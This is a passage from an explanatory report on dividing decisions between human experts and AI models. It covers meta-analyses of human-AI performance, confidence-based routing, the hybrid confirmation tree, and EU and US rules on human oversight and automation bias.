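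*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off to the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. In 1986 they compared hierarchies, where every decision-maker must approve a proposal, with polyarchies, where one approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad proposals but also reject more good ones.

Experts may also have only a limited number of vetoes. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) shows mathematically that an expert in this position should use a veto only if it gains more than she could expect from saving it.

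Suppose the analyst has one veto and two decisions left. Half the time a veto gains nothing, and otherwise it gains between $0 and $200,000, with every amount equally likely. Saving the veto for the last decision is worth $50,000 on average, so she should use it on the first only if it would gain more than that. With three decisions left, she should require a gain of more than about $78,000 to use it on the first. If a few vetoes could prevent enormous losses, she should be even more patient.

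Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could override the usual rule for assigning housing. They did so most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. They may have been using up a limited allowance early, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

Audits are better at revealing that a model has a problem than at catching each mistake. If 2% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But it will include only about three of the 200 errors, and the rest will go uncorrected unless the auditors find a common cause. Auditing therefore suits decisions that the manufacturer can reverse, such as an order for bolts, better than decisions that are hard to reverse, such as renewing a sole supplier's contract.

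### How combinations compare with people or AI alone

Most experiments have tested the first arrangement, in which AI advises and a person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results on generative AI from 420 papers, using data up to 26 October 2026. They measured each result by Hedges' g, which puts different measures of performance on a common scale:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

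with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. If analysts working alone scored 70% on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 would mean that analysts with AI scored about 75%.

People with AI did better than people alone (average g of 0.53 over 1,955 results, plausible range 0.45 to 0.61), a gain that Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (average g of −0.35 over 171 results, plausible range −0.52 to −0.18). Vaccaro and colleagues reserve the word synergy for combinations that beat both.

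The second comparison covers fewer results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It also sets a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether the human or the AI will do better. When their true abilities are close, the one that scores higher also tends to be the luckier one, so comparing the combination with that score makes it look slightly worse than it is.

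These averages are a poor guide to what will happen in any one workplace, because in both comparisons about 93% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments from the 54 in the second comparison, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, AI improved people's performance most when the AI alone was better than they were. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The analysis tested many such features separately, so some of these links may be due to chance or to other differences between the experiments.

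AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis. An AI from another developer checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% on which full papers to include, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

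The same researchers found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). That analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and shares hardly any studies with the new one. Combinations of people and AI had an average g of 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The plausible ranges overlap with the new ones, so there is no clear sign that the shortfall has grown or shrunk.

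In the 2024 analysis, synergy occurred when people were better than the AI, with the combination beating both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate in both cases.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
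| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, AI advice works best for experts who are already better than the model, and an organisation whose model is clearly better than its experts may lose accuracy by using it only to advise them.

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The shortfall is therefore mainly evidence against having AI advise human decision-makers, and much weaker evidence about other ways of combining people and AI. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks chosen in advance by the researchers. Their average g was 0.22, which could be due to chance.

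*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also includes dividing up roles as one of its principles for designing such teams. The manufacturer might have the model analyse the accounts while the analyst phones the supplier's other customers.

### Conversation with a model

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They reanalysed ChatBench, the experiment with online workers that Kong and colleagues had also used. In it, 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after chatting with one of two models.

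People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and chatting with Llama raised it by 16. They call these gains synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues would call them augmentation, because they are measured against people alone. The stronger evidence for synergy is that people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself.

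Both findings depend on the estimate of the AI's accuracy when it works alone. In Kong and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4o alone was 88% accurate, slightly above the 85% for workers who used it, so the analysis showed no synergy. The two analyses used different parts of the data. The test format also matters, because models usually do better on such problems when they can write out their reasoning than when they must answer with a single letter. If GPT-4o could solve a problem in a chat but not in the test, a person who copied its answer would appear to have contributed something.

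Conversation may still have advantages over fixed advice. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not ask it anything. The advice helped people when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without AI.

Working well with AI was also a different skill from solving problems alone. People who were better at judging what the AI was likely to know benefited more from using it, but did no better without it. A manufacturer's best analyst may therefore not be the best person to put in charge of using the model.

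### Learning from feedback

People can learn when to trust a model only if they find out whether it was right, and most experiments don't give them that feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included any groups that learned the correct answers as they went along.

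| Conditions in the experiment | Average g against the better of the two | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may make an AI persuasive whether or not it is right, while feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But the estimate in the last row is based on only 24 results, and its range includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the better results in studies with feedback may have another cause.

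The manufacturer's analyst would normally wait a year for feedback on a bankruptcy prediction. She could get it faster by practising on past suppliers whose outcomes she doesn't know. For each one, she would see the model's score and its reasons, then find out what happened to the supplier.

### Sorting cases by confidence

If experts struggle to tell good advice from bad, the organisation can instead decide in advance who handles which cases. The simplest method is to let the model decide cases where its stated confidence is high and pass the rest to an expert. An invented example with 1,000 suppliers shows where to set the threshold.

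| Model's confidence | Suppliers | Model right | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 97% | 85% |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 88% | 80% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 64% | 74% |

The model alone would judge 89.8% of these suppliers correctly, and the analyst alone 82.1%. If the analyst reviews only the 150 suppliers in the last row, overall accuracy rises to 91.3%. If she also reviews the 250 in the middle row, for a total of 400, accuracy falls to 89.3%. The model's confidence is lower for that middle group, but so is hers, and the model is still right more often.

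The manufacturer should therefore pass a case to the analyst when the analyst is likely to do better than the model, rather than whenever the model is unsure. To judge this, it needs records of how both did on similar cases. More elaborate systems learn from such records when to rely on the person and when on the model. Both approaches are difficult if outcomes are rare or the model changes.

Using AI to sort cases by risk can save experts a lot of work. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women who had mammograms. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the images that the AI gave the highest risk score, and one radiologist read the others. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.1 in the ordinary group.

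The trial can't show how much of that success came from sorting, because the radiologists also saw the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. It isn't evidence for letting AI clear patients by itself either, because at least one human read every image.

### Asking a second expert when the first disagrees with the AI

Combining the independent judgements of experts and models by formula has a better record than having one advise the other. Berger, Burton and colleagues describe synergy as well documented for such combinations, and the statistical combination in the chest X-ray experiment outperformed most of the radiologists. But the organisation needs past results to set the formula's weights.

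Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a simpler procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. An expert and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second expert breaks the tie. At least one expert therefore supports every decision, and neither expert sees the AI's answer before judging.

accuracy = share of cases both get right + share in dispute × second expert's accuracy on disputed cases

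In the earlier example of 100 suppliers, the analyst is right on 80, the model is right on 90 and their errors are independent. They are both right on 72 suppliers and disagree on 26. A second analyst who is right 80% of the time settles about 21 of those disagreements correctly, which brings the total to about 93, compared with 90 for the model alone. The first analyst and the model are both wrong on the other two suppliers, and nobody catches those errors.

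To match the model, the second analyst has to be right about at least 18 of the 26 disputed suppliers, or 69%. If she has the same training and reads the same files as the first analyst, she may repeat his mistakes. If she always agreed with him, she would be right about only eight.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* compares this procedure with a majority vote among three people. In six sets of real judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer and world events, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Berger and colleagues calculate that it works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people or slightly better, and when people's mistakes are less similar to the AI's than to one another's.

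*Beyond AI advice* compares the procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the procedure was still better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

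The gain came from how people handled disagreements between the first person and the AI. The table shows how often the final answer was right in those cases.

| Procedure | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject a lot of good advice. People brought in second were more willing to side with the AI, partly because they had no earlier answer to defend. They also accepted more of its errors, but the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

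These averages imply that the second person was right in about 62% of disputed cases, while advised people were right in about 52%. Following the AI in every dispute would also have been right about 62% of the time, so the procedure was on average about as accurate as the AI alone, although it did better in some datasets. An organisation that cared only about average accuracy could often have saved the cost of the experts. The procedure is more attractive if a person must approve every decision.

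It also needs more labour than advice does. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, ranging from 22% to 49% across datasets. At the average rate, the gain of 4.45 points pays for the extra judgements if a wrong decision costs more than about seven times as much as one expert judgement. A bankruptcy would easily cost that much, but a wrongly sorted customer review probably wouldn't.

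Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled experts for breaking ties. In their data, when the first person came from the weakest third, adding a tie-breaker from the top third worked 17 points better than giving that person AI advice, but adding one from the weakest third worked slightly worse than AI advice.

These tests reconstructed the procedure from judgements that people had already made, without any organisation running it, so nobody knew they were settling a dispute. A tie-breaker who knew might take more care, or might guess which answer came from the AI and favour or reject it for that reason.

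### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The law limits how organisations can divide authority between experts and models when a decision concerns a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

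A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to some scores in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

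The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would say that it had decided nothing, and the bank would be unable to explain the score to the applicant.

Under this reasoning, whether a decision is automated depends on what settles it, not just on who signs it. In the earlier example, the model excluded 248 of the 256 job applicants before the hiring manager looked at any of them. The choice among the other eight could count as a human decision because the manager interviewed them, but the 248 probably have a strong argument that their rejections were automated.

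The rule would not protect the manufacturer's supplier, because the GDPR covers people, not companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The article's term for this tendency is automation bias.

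The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Article 14, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness but not scoring a company's risk. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

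Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The results from trained physicians in the Pakistani trial suggest that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on developers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a developer puts a warning in the manual, the employer still decides how many files each reviewer has to clear in a day.

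The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation guards against one reviewer copying the other, although the system's match may still influence both.

### Independent challenge in US bank guidance

US bank regulators focus on who tests a model before and during its use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

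The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, monitoring the model for deterioration and validating models that the bank buys. The guidance is likely to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

But banks don't have to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve says supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It would cover a bank's statistical credit score, but a bank that uses a language model to write its credit memos has to work out its own controls.

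### Whether human review gives cover to flawed systems

Requiring human review can make a bad system easier to adopt. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also concluded that the promise of oversight lets agencies use flawed algorithms without fixing them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

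Human review can also shift blame from the organisation to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A reviewer who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, but the employer can still blame the reviewer for signing off a file that turns out to be wrong.

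Defenders of human review reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* notes that an expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. Someone who loses a job or a loan also needs a person who can hear their side and reverse the decision. An applicant may be able to show that the system confused them with somebody else, an error that improving its average accuracy would not reveal.

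The accountability argument for human review works only if reviewers have enough time, information and authority to overrule the system. Otherwise, it justifies holding the employer responsible for the system, and a reviewer's signature adds no further accountability.

The argument from contestability is stronger, because an appeal often brings evidence that was not in the model's inputs. Reviewing only the appeals also takes less work. If 10 of the 248 rejected applicants appeal, the manager can read those 10 files properly, which would be hard to do for all 248. But people can appeal only if they know that a model rejected them and why, and many who have good grounds will never try. An employer that offers appeals still has to test whether the model rejects the wrong people.

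Green proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. For a hiring system, the employer could have recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's ranking, then compare their choices with those of the reviewers who did see it. If the reviewers almost never overturned the rejection of an applicant whom the recruiters would have interviewed, the employer could not claim that human review protected applicants.
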